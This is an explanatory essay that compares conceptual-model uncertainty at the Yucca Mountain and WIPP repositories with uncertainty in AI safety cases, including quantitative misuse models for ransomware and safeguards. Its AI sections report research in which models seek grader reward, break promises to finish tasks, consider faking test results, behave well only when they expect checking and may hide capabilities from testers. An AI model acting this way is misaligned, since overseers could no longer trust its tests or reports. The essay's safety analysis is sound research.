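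The hypothesis mattered because a water table rise of about 300 metres would flood the repository. DOE asked the National Research Council for an independent study, and its panel concluded in *Ground Water at Yucca Mountain* (1992) that the site was not at risk from groundwater. The panel attributed the surface calcite to rain and ordinary desert soil processes, and other features to the much older volcanic activity that built the mountain.

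Charles Archambeau, a critic of the panel, sent the Council a report that raised serious charges about the panel's scientific integrity, according to *Analysis of the Letter and Report from Charles B. Archambeau* (Alterman, 1993). Later work on tiny pockets of fluid in the minerals showed that some had formed at 70–90°C, only 30 to 50 metres below the surface. Harper reports that DOE attributed this to slow heating from a body of magma to the north, but that two critics ran a numerical test and found that the magma could not have supplied enough heat.

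The Driller's *Yucca Mountain Water Explored* describes a hearing where Jean Cline, who had led a two-year study of the minerals, agreed that hot water had once been present. Cline thought the cause was probably gradual temperature change over millions of years. Hot water in the distant past is weak evidence of future flooding unless whatever heated and moved it is still active. The panel's conclusion therefore seems better supported, even if the source of the heat remains in dispute.

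In the standard model, gravity moves the water, and no heat or water enters through the base. Widening the parameter ranges, including the one for downward flow, would therefore not have produced any samples with water rising from below. If the panel was wrong, the 300 dose curves from 2008 would not show the error.

### Brine in the salt at WIPP

WIPP's early planners expected hardly any brine to flow from the salt into the repository. Larson's *Development of the Conceptual Models for Chemical Conditions and Hydrology* describes how that expectation changed. The first experiments on gas from the waste, in the 1970s, assumed an essentially dry repository in which microbes would be the main source of gas. The project's environmental impact statement then found little danger from gas pressure as long as each drum produced less than 5 moles of gas a year (about 120 litres at ordinary temperature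 and pressure). The project stopped its gas experiments until it had data from underground.

Excavation at the repository level began in 1982, and brine soon seeped from the walls and collected in short boreholes. Scientists concluded that brine filled tiny spaces between the salt crystals. They also estimated that the salt was several orders of magnitude less permeable than the impact statement had assumed. Brine could corrode the steel drums and produce hydrogen, which the less permeable salt would trap. The experiments resumed in the late 1980s and confirmed that corrosion could be a major source of gas if brine was present. In humid air without brine, corrosion was negligible.

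The calculation of how gas escapes works for any permeability, so a much wider range for the salt's permeability could have covered the later value. Corrosion is harder to cover, because an analyst modeling a dry repository had no reason to widen the range for the amount of gas. However, the experimenters of the 1970s had already described the alternative, as others had at Yucca Mountain. They had concluded that if the repository contained brine, hydrogen from corrosion would be the main gas.

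The high-pressure brine below the repository was a separate discovery. In 1975 a borehole struck brine at the first site planners had chosen, and they moved the site several miles. In 1981 another borehole struck it about a mile north of the new site's centre. The brine matters mainly if someone drills through the waste into it, but the early work concentrated on an undisturbed repository. Once the assessments included drilling, the chance of hitting the brine became an ordinary input.

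### From past surprises to present doubt

Bredehoeft's rate could be used as w₀, the weight reserved for missing models. With w₀ at 25% in the earlier two-model example, the chance of exceeding the limit would be between 7% and 32%. The range is wide because the rate contains no information about what the missing model would predict.

The rate of surprises may also be the wrong value for w₀, because it counts models that had been proposed but neglected along with models that nobody had proposed, and only the second kind belongs in w₀. In the Yucca Mountain and WIPP cases, scientists had described something close to the later view before the data forced the change. Better weights on the existing list would have helped in those cases, without a reserve.

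The rate could be higher or lower for a repository. Bredehoeft warns that doubt about the conceptual model grows when predictions extend far into the future, and a repository assessment extends much further than most groundwater studies. But few aquifers are investigated as much as these two sites were, and a model that still fits the data from a tunnel and hundreds of boreholes may be less likely to fail than a typical one.

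Past cases don't show whether the next error in a conceptual model would overstate or understate a site's safety. Faster flow through cracks reduces safety by shortening the time water takes to reach the water table. But in 1983 one geologist argued that it made the site better, because water that drains quickly spends less time in contact with the waste. At WIPP, less permeable salt slows brine but also traps gas.

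A large error in one part of a model may have little effect on the final result. Estimates of water flow at Yucca Mountain rose about tenfold, yet when DOE reweighted its infiltration maps for the NRC, the calculated dose hardly changed. *Dealing with Uncertainties in Geological Prediction for Radioactive Waste Repositories* reports that some WIPP scenarios looked potentially catastrophic but gave acceptable doses once analysts worked through them. However, those calculations used the revised models, so they do not rule out another surprise.

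Bredehoeft offers no simple solution beyond staying open to change and collecting as much data as possible, by every applicable method. Using different methods can expose an error that one kind of data would miss. At Yucca Mountain, a 1982 study of borehole temperatures put the flow through the repository rock at 8 millimetres a year, two years before the project settled on 0.5 millimetres a year.

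## AI safety cases: competing accounts of how a model generalizes

A developer who tests an AI system before release has much the same difficulty as the hydrologists at Yucca Mountain, because the safety claim covers many more conditions than the tests do. To extend the results to untested conditions, the developer needs an account of how the system generalizes, meaning how training shaped its behaviour in those conditions. This account serves as a conceptual model, and as with the 25 models of Yucca Flat, several accounts can fit the same results about equally well.

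### How AI safety cases express confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a template for arguing that a system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The template's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The narrower claims supporting it are that the system, even without safeguards, would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Other safety cases rely on safeguards to contain a capable system, or on trusting a capable system not to cause harm. Those based on trust depend most on how the system generalizes.

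A probability can be inside an argument, as in "the chance of damage above a certain amount is at most 1%", or outside it, as a measure of how much to believe the argument. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and can be 95% confident because their sunny forecasts have been wrong one time in 20. In a repository assessment, the CCDF is inside the argument, and doubt about the function f behind it stays outside unless the analysts include it. The developer of a new AI system, unlike the forecaster, has very little past record to learn from.

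Barrett and colleagues calculated the confidence for a small fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each component needed 99.3%:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Adding the doubts gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. If confidence in each of the seven components were 95%, the product would be only about 70%. They think developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3% for claims that involve judgements about the future, and harder still for a full safety case.

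They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. But if all the arguments assume that use will resemble testing, they can fail together, like repository barriers that depend on the same hypothesis.

Doubts about assumptions appear in these safety cases as "defeaters", specific reasons why the argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. A rival account of generalization would count as a defeater. An alternative conceptual model is more informative, because analysts can run it to see how bad the outcome would be if it were right.

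Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for treating a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence.

### Four accounts of what a model learned

Most of the evidence comes from large language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on what the model does, not why, so a high score is compatible with several accounts of what the model learned.

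| Account | In ordinary tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| It learned the intended aim | Passes, apart from honest mistakes | Fails about as often as in tests |
| It seeks whatever its grader rewards | Passes wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour | May fail where the grader is flawed or absent |
| It learned habits tied to particular contexts | Passes in contexts like those in training | Failures cluster in unfamiliar contexts |
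| Narrow training shifted its character broadly | Passes on the trained task but may fail unrelated tests | Similar faults appear in many unrelated settings |

In a well-known example of a context-bound habit, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the coin was at the right-hand end, both behaviors earned the same score. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing language models similarly, as collections of computations that particular contexts activate.

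Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which are easy to confuse. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend, and it seeks reward when it works out what would score well and acts on that. A boat that learned to spin in circles for points in a racing game was hacking without seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A model that considers faking its test results, but decides that a grader would notice, is seeking without hacking. Because this model doesn't cheat, looking for cheating won't reveal that it seeks reward.

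The reward-seeking row of the table covers several accounts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motivations, including pursuing reward over a whole training episode and pursuing the return on each action. More than one row can also be true of the same model. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on habits about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its RL training.

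### Evidence that models track their graders

Højmark and colleagues, at the safety group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, looked for a test to distinguish reward-seeking from pursuit of the intended aim. Both accounts predict the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and the developer.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's, the two preferences were the other way round. The documents described only what each party wanted, because a description of models obeying the grader might have led the copy to imitate them. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how far the model follows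 the grader:

gap = (rate when the grader wants the behaviour and the developer doesn't) − (rate when the developer wants it and the grader doesn't)

Changing beliefs about the grader alone had not worked in early trials, because models inferred that the other parties must want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a capability-focused RL run with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

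| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so an ordinary test would have exposed the behaviour. The contrast helps explain why it behaved this way. A version that believed the grader rewarded honesty would keep its promise 91% of the time, and its developer might wrongly conclude that the model cared about honesty.

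The other tests used trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided increasingly with the grader as the RL run went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The open model gpt-oss-120b moved 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference on average, while a copy that had learned to cheat on its tests moved 86 points.

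In a reasonable check of the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But the results come from coding tasks and cover versions of o3 that had no safety training, so they don't show what a released model would do with no grader present.

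vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. One replication on a different model can't refute the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that the weight given to reward-seeking for one model applies to another.

Even for o3, it isn't settled which account is correct. Some people who saw the reasoning o3 wrote at the end of the capability run thought the model simply pursued reward on each episode, and they found this less worrying. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* replies that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". The 78-point gap supports that caution, because it shows that beliefs about the grader drive the behaviour but doesn't show what the model would do in work that nobody grades.

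### Which traits spread in training

Context-bound habits can spread even though nobody rewards them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for this and find that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. If s is 1 for a response that shows some trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability, then

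change in how common the trait is = covariance of ω and s

Suppose half of a model's responses follow the user's hint. If a training step makes those responses 1.1 times as probable and the rest 0.9 times, the share that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%. The rise is the same whether following the hint caused the higher scores or was only correlated with them.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with half a billion parameters. It answered four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In training, the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The test used 512 questions with wrong hints. After 100 training steps, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

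Following the hint worked better than guessing at random, which is right only 25% of the time. A developer who tested such a model with hints that were 90% accurate would see a score of about 90% and could easily mistake that for skill at arithmetic. The experiment is small and the task simple, but it shows how a test that resembles training can fail to detect a habit like this one.

Soubki and colleagues also point out that a trait can't spread this way if no response shows it. A model's behavior before RL therefore affects which account is likely to be true afterwards.

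Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, if training is spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one gets 1% of the reinforcement, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can get all of it.

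The intended aim, like reward-seeking, works in every environment where the grader rewards it. More varied training should therefore lower the weight on context-bound habits but do little to separate the intended aim from reward-seeking. The standard remedy for a bad habit is to add training cases where the habit fails, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly scores well on those cases too.

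### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it supports the account in which narrow training shifts a model's character. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which training on overt reward-hacking also increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Their own gpt-oss-120b result is similar, because the cheating model followed the grader on tests outside its training.

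In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried the reverse. They built realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, and used RL to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, report that this improved results on several alignment benchmarks, and they tried to reproduce it with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The model improved in fields outside its training and held up better when prompts told it to adopt a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

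Training on a narrow set of examples can shift a model's behaviour broadly, for better or worse, but how far depends on the model. Of the rival accounts, this one is probably the easiest to check, because it predicts faults in tests unrelated to the training. A developer who tests only the trained task would miss these faults. Later training on chat prompts might also remove them from chat but leave them in other kinds of work.

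### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

Some invented numbers show how much a rival account can matter. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its safety tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, provided that use resembles testing.

Now give 5% weight to an account in which the model also passes every test but fails 20% of the time in use. If r is the failure rate under the main account,

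expected failure rate in use = 0.95 × r + 0.05 × 20%

The second term alone is 1%, ten times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. More tests of the same kind barely help:

| Tests, all passed | 95% limit if use resembles testing | Expected failure rate in use, with r at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

The rival account's weight stays at 5% because both accounts predict a clean record, and Bayes' rule moves weight only towards the account that predicted the data better. Passing more tests could even raise the rival's weight. If r were 0.1%, the main account would predict about three failures in 3,000 tests, with only a 5% chance of none, so a clean record would raise the rival's weight from 5% to about 51%. Most people would more sensibly conclude that r is lower than 0.1%, but the tests still give no reason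 to doubt the rival.

Under one account the system almost never fails, and under the other it fails one time in five. Neither account predicts the average failure rate of 1%, just as neither model predicts the mean dose in the two-model example. A decision-maker who saw only the average wouldn't know about these two possibilities.

### Weights, separate arguments and tests that discriminate

A developer could respond by weighting the accounts, making a separate argument for each, or choosing tests for which the accounts predict different results. Højmark and colleagues offer a test of the third kind. The first two responses are inferences from repository practice, and Barrett and colleagues do not propose either for accounts of generalization.

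Weighting the competing accounts would follow the volcano elicitation for Yucca Mountain, in which experts assigned probabilities to rival models. This would give a single expected failure rate that still counts minority accounts. The weights would be hard to defend, however. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about these systems. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as the panel of experts when a safety case needs probabilities. That makes the procedure easier to repeat, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

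Risk dilution can also occur here if the developer weights the accounts equally and lists several slightly different versions of the intended aim. A model can seek reward in one context and follow habits in another, so weights that treat the accounts as mutually exclusive may not describe it well.

A developer could make a separate safety argument for each account, following Gallegos and Brown, who would accept a site only if it complied under every model consistent with the data. Ordinary tests might be enough for the intended-aim account. To address reward-seeking, the developer might limit the system to work whose results someone can check reliably, and to address context-bound habits, to contexts the tests covered. This approach leads directly to limits on use and doesn't require agreement on a weight for each account. If those limits cut the failure rate under the rival account from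 20% to 0.5%, that account's contribution to the expected rate falls from 1% to 0.025%, with its weight still at 5%. The drawback, as with repositories, is that one far-fetched account that nobody can refute would block a useful system.

Only new evidence can lower the weight itself. Take the promise test in the condition where the model believes that the grader rewards completing the task. Suppose a model with the intended aim would break the promise 10% of the time and a reward-seeker 85% of the time. One kept promise is then

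0.90 / 0.15 = 6

times as probable under the intended aim. Two kept promises, if they are independent, cut the rival's weight from 5% to about 0.15%. Two trials would do what 300,000 ordinary tests could not.

That figure is too optimistic, because all the trials use the same method. Højmark and colleagues report that in some environments their models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs, in which case a reward-seeker would keep its promises as often as any other model. The rival's weight would then stay above about 1.6% however many trials were run, and it would still add 0.3% to the expected failure rate. A test with different weaknesses would help more than repeating this one.

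Training records might provide such evidence. If graders rewarded behaviour the developer didn't want, or if the hints in training were usually right, that affected the weights before anyone ran a test. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to include evidence from development for broader reasons, but it would also be useful here because it doesn't come from the model's behaviour in tests.

It seems best to start with tests for which the accounts predict different results, since these can make the other choices easier. If the tests don't rule out a rival account, a separate safety argument for it, with limits on the model's use, is more useful than a disputed weight. Weights are still worth calculating to see how much the answer depends on them. In the example, the rival adds less than 0.1% to the expected failure rate only if its weight is below 0.5%.

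### Retesting and withdrawal

An AI developer can reply that these problems are less serious for AI than for a repository, because a developer can watch a system in use, test it again and withdraw it if something goes wrong, while nobody can observe the next 10,000 years at WIPP. The developer would soon detect a system that failed 20% of the time, since it would have a 96% chance of failing at least once in its first 14 uses.

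This reply is strong when failures are easy to see and correct. A limited release in which someone checks every result would then provide much better evidence than more tests. Thirty checked uses without a failure would cut the rival account's weight from 5% to less than 0.01%.

It is weaker when failures are hard to notice. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker under a flawed grader pursues what looks correct rather than what is correct. If users notice only one failure in 100, the developer needs about 1,500 uses for a 95% chance of hearing about one, and by then about 300 failures have occurred. Withdrawing the model doesn't undo harm already done, and a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights.

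Retesting has the original problem if the new tests resemble the old ones. It also has to continue, because further training can change which account is right. The gap in the promise test grew from 16 points to 78 within a single RL run, so a safety case written for the early version would not have applied to the late one.

Results checked during deployment are also harder to interpret under the reward-seeking account. Højmark and colleagues count a deployment monitor as a grader, so a model that expects someone to check its work may behave as it did in the tests. Thirty checked uses in new situations are therefore good evidence against context-bound habits, but weaker evidence about how the model would behave when it doesn't expect anyone to check its work.

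## AI safety cases: competing accounts of misuse

An AI system that generalizes exactly as its developer intended can still help someone commit a crime. A safety case therefore also needs an account of misuse: who would try to cause harm, what stops them now, and how much the system's help would change that. Most quantitative versions multiply four numbers:

expected harm per year = N × m × p × D

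N is the number of actors who would try, m is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the harm from each success. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists the same four factors as the ways AI could add to the risk. Analysts estimate the harm with and without AI and call the difference "uplift".

In an example with invented numbers, 100 actors each make two attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and each success causes $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the chance of success and attracts 50 more actors, the expected harm rises to $30 million a year, an uplift of $20 million.

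### A model of ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of this kind, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage. The most detailed example is about criminal groups that break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

They first estimated the risk without AI. To get the number of groups, they started with about 700 criminals and gangs that use rented ransomware and multiplied by a series of fractions, such as the share that attack companies of this size. That left about ten groups, with a 90% range from 1 to 40. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to get through a series of steps, such as gaining entry and copying the data, and the estimated chances of success at each step multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack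 costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery. The total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Estimators judged how each input to the risk calculation would change if the criminals had an AI system that could complete benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess and a range for each input. The computer fitted a distribution to each range, then drew a value from each distribution and calculated the expected harm, repeating the draw and calculation 100,000 times.

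| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A system that completes all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million in the first row isn't comparable to the nearly identical figure without AI, because one is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the other is a product of best guesses. Comparing averages, Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine models.

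The estimates in the table come from a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts also estimated the inputs for this example and predicted much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight models had no human panel. In two of them, the risk fell when attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which lowered the average because they were narrower and more symmetric than the lopsided ranges in the estimates without AI. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

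### A safety case that relies on safeguards

The ransomware model assumes that criminals have full use of the AI system. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, consider a hypothetical developer whose system could help with a serious attack but has safeguards that make it refuse. The main claim is that the expected harm stays below a threshold. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their risk formula is

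R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the harm per success, p(t) is the chance of success for a novice who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. AI raises p(t) because the same time achieves more. Safeguards lower it again by using up some of the novice's time. The developer pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and measures how long this takes them.

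In an example with invented numbers, novices make 20 attempts a year, spend 100 days on each, and do $1 billion of harm with each success. The chance of success is 1% without AI and 3% with an unprotected AI system. If safeguards use up 40 of the 100 days, the novice has the same chance of success as someone who spends 60 days with the unprotected system, say 1.5%. The expected harm is $200 million a year without AI, $600 million with the unprotected system and $300 million with safeguards. The safeguards therefore reduce the uplift from $400 million to $100 million a year.

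Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working for everyone. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attempts take a long time. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so the claim would still hold.

This part of the argument does not require estimating the probability that the safeguards will fail. It resembles Gallegos and Brown's rule that a repository site must comply under every credible model. However, the three-month figure depends on the example's inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the example a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

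### What the calculations sample and what they fix

Who attempts misuse, when they try, and whether a particular attempt succeeds are matters of chance. How much the AI system helps is a fact the analysts don't know. The WIPP assessment put chance in an inner loop and lack of knowledge in an outer one.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use only the outer loop. Each pass draws one value for every input and calculates an average harm, so the ranges in the ransomware table show uncertainty about the average, much like the expected dose curves for Yucca Mountain. They considered two loops but wanted to keep the first version simple. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues instead keeps the inputs fixed and draws random starting times for the attempts.

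Leaving chance out of the ransomware model makes little difference. If attempts are independent, 2,000 of them with a 6.4% chance of success each give an average of 128 successes, with a standard deviation of about 11. By comparison, the 95th percentile in the first row of the table is about 200 times the 5th. Chance matters much more for rare attacks. An expected harm of $10 million a year could mean a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion, and a distribution of averages wouldn't show that. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given amount of harm, which a CCDF shows.

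The harm from each successful attack also varies a lot. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) says that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. The estimators in the ransomware model gave ranges for the average damage, not for the damage in the worst attacks. Murray and colleagues think this probably underestimates the risk where rare attacks are extremely damaging, and recommend modelling those attacks separately.

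Neither calculation samples alternative model structures. Murray and colleagues describe the ranges as uncertainty "within the bounds of the model", the same limitation that critics found in repository assessments. In the ransomware model, an attack must succeed at every step, and defenders don't react to the attackers' use of AI. Networks of this kind can include a "leak" term for routes to success that nobody has modelled, similar in purpose to w₀, the weight reserved for missing models. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they may have missed some routes.

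Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, including that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that AI affects the risk only by saving time. They admit that some are false but say that all six can be made conservative.

### Information or practical skill

One disagreement about structure concerns what stops most would-be attackers now. It could be that they don't know what to do, or that they know but can't carry it out. Suppose an attack needs both knowledge and practical skill, and 1% of attempts succeed today. Two accounts fit that record equally well:

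| | Has the knowledge | Can carry it out | Success today | Success if AI supplies all the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is the bottleneck | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Practical skill is the bottleneck | 90% | 1.1% | 1% | 1.1% |

AI multiplies the risk by ten under one account and raises it by about a tenth under the other. No amount of data on how often past attempts succeeded could distinguish the two accounts, just as water levels alone couldn't distinguish two aquifers with different flows. Widening the range for p would cover both results but wouldn't show which measurement would determine which account is right.

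A trial that compares people with and without AI could help distinguish the two accounts, provided that it includes the practical part. If participants only have to write a plan, the trial will show a large benefit from AI under both accounts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues more generally that automated tests, expert red teams and trials with human participants each involve their own assumptions about the attacker. Automated tests, for example, are easy to repeat but poorly represent the back-and-forth of a real attempt.

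The ransomware model can partly represent this disagreement, because it has a separate probability for each step and AI can help more with some than with others. But the evidence for some steps is weak. For ransom negotiation, the analysts had no good benchmark, so they used one that includes cryptography puzzles. The model by Clymer and colleagues has a single curve for the chance of success. The assumption that AI only saves time would be wrong if AI could give novices an ability they would never develop on their own.

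### Attackers who respond

Criminals may make more attempts when attempts start to succeed. Murray and colleagues let AI change both the number of actors and their chance of success, but they don't model the effect of one on the other, although they expect a higher chance of success to attract more actors. (They do draw all the inputs in a pass from the same expert, which preserves some of the connection.)

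Suppose that, with AI, each attempt's chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and the number of attempts is equally likely to be 100 or 300. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of successes is 4, and there is a 25% chance of the worst combination, which gives 9. If the higher chance of success always comes with more attempts, the range of each input stays the same, but the expected number rises to 5 and the chance of the worst combination rises to 50%.

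New attackers may also be less skilled than existing ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents a model in which AI attracts less capable actors to the hardest kinds of intrusion, and most of them fail. If 100 existing attempts succeed 10% of the time and 100 new ones succeed 2% of the time, successes rise from 10 to 12 while the overall success rate falls from 10% to 6%. An analyst who looked only at the success rate would wrongly conclude that AI had reduced the danger.

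Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses. Murray and colleagues left this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Their results could be too high if defenders catch up.

The safeguards case is vulnerable to a rush of new attackers, because its simulation assumes that news of a failed safeguard doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. If the added risk is proportional to both time and the number of attempts, three times as many attempts would shorten the three months to one, leaving no margin if the developer takes the full month it has promised to act within.

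### One success or a thousand

Whether attacks succeed independently can matter more than any of the inputs. Take 1,000 actors who each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose one shared cause decides every attempt. For example, everyone might follow the same AI-written instructions, which either work or don't. All 1,000 attempts then have a 0.1% chance of succeeding together, and otherwise none succeed. Each actor still has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and the expected number of successes is still one.

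| Number of successes | Chance if independent | Chance with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 0.1% |
| At least 3 | 8% | 0.1% |
| At least 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

The two columns are points on two CCDFs. The curve for independent attempts starts high and falls steeply, while the other is low and flat up to 1,000. The curves cross between five and six successes.

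For n attempts that each have a chance p of success, with a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the number of successes is

n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is about 1 for independent attempts (ρ = 0) and about 1,000 for the shared cause (ρ = 1). Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large as for independent attempts, because there are so many pairs of attempts.

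Which case is worse depends on the rule. If WIPP's limits applied to the number of successful attacks, the chance of more than one success would have to be below 1 in 10, and the chance of more than ten below 1 in 1,000. The independent case would fail the first limit, with a 26% chance of more than one success, and easily pass the second. The shared-cause case would easily pass the first but narrowly fail the second, because its chance of more than ten successes is exactly 1 in 1,000.

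If each successful attack does the same harm, the expected harm is the same whether successes are independent or correlated. Assuming independence then makes no difference to a limit on expected harm, like the one in the safeguards case. But 1,000 attacks at once could overwhelm the people who respond to them and do far more than 1,000 times the harm of one. For a limit on the probability of harm, the assumption can't be conservative for every purpose, because it is pessimistic about the chance of at least one success and optimistic about the chance of ten or more.

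Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that the system helps, giving each actor a 1% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it doesn't help and every actor fails. The expected number of successes is again one, but the chance of at least one is now about 10%, and if the system does help, about ten successes are expected. The attempts are independent once the analysts know whether the system helps. Until then, their uncertainty acts as a shared cause, because one success would make the others more likely.

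An error in the evidence can affect several misuse models at once. All nine models by Murray and colleagues depend on benchmark scores. If testers fail to elicit a system's full capabilities, or the system hides them, all nine will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues think the probability of this would outweigh every other input if they included it. Adding the nine results as if their errors were independent would make the total look more certain than it is.

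### Releasing the weights

A developer that runs a system on its own computers can change the safeguards, ban users or switch the system off. It loses this control with an open-weight release, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make the system work) and run the system elsewhere. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divides the chance of success at one step of an attack into the chance of getting access to the AI's capabilities and the chance of succeeding with that access. After an open-weight release, a cautious analyst would set the chance of access to 1, as the ransomware model in effect does.

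The safety case by Clymer and colleagues would not hold if the developer released the model's weights. It requires the developer to keep the safeguards in place and correct problems within a month, and the developer can do neither for copies on other people's computers. Clymer and colleagues exclude open-weight systems from their argument, though they mention that a developer might instead argue that a release would strengthen society's defences enough to make up for the misuse.

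The ability to correct mistakes also determines how much a minority account matters. Suppose an account with a weight of 10% predicts 12 successful attacks a year, and the main account predicts almost none. If the developer would notice the problem and withdraw the system after a month, the minority account adds only 0.1 to the expected number of attacks. If the AI model's weights stay in use for five years, it adds 6.

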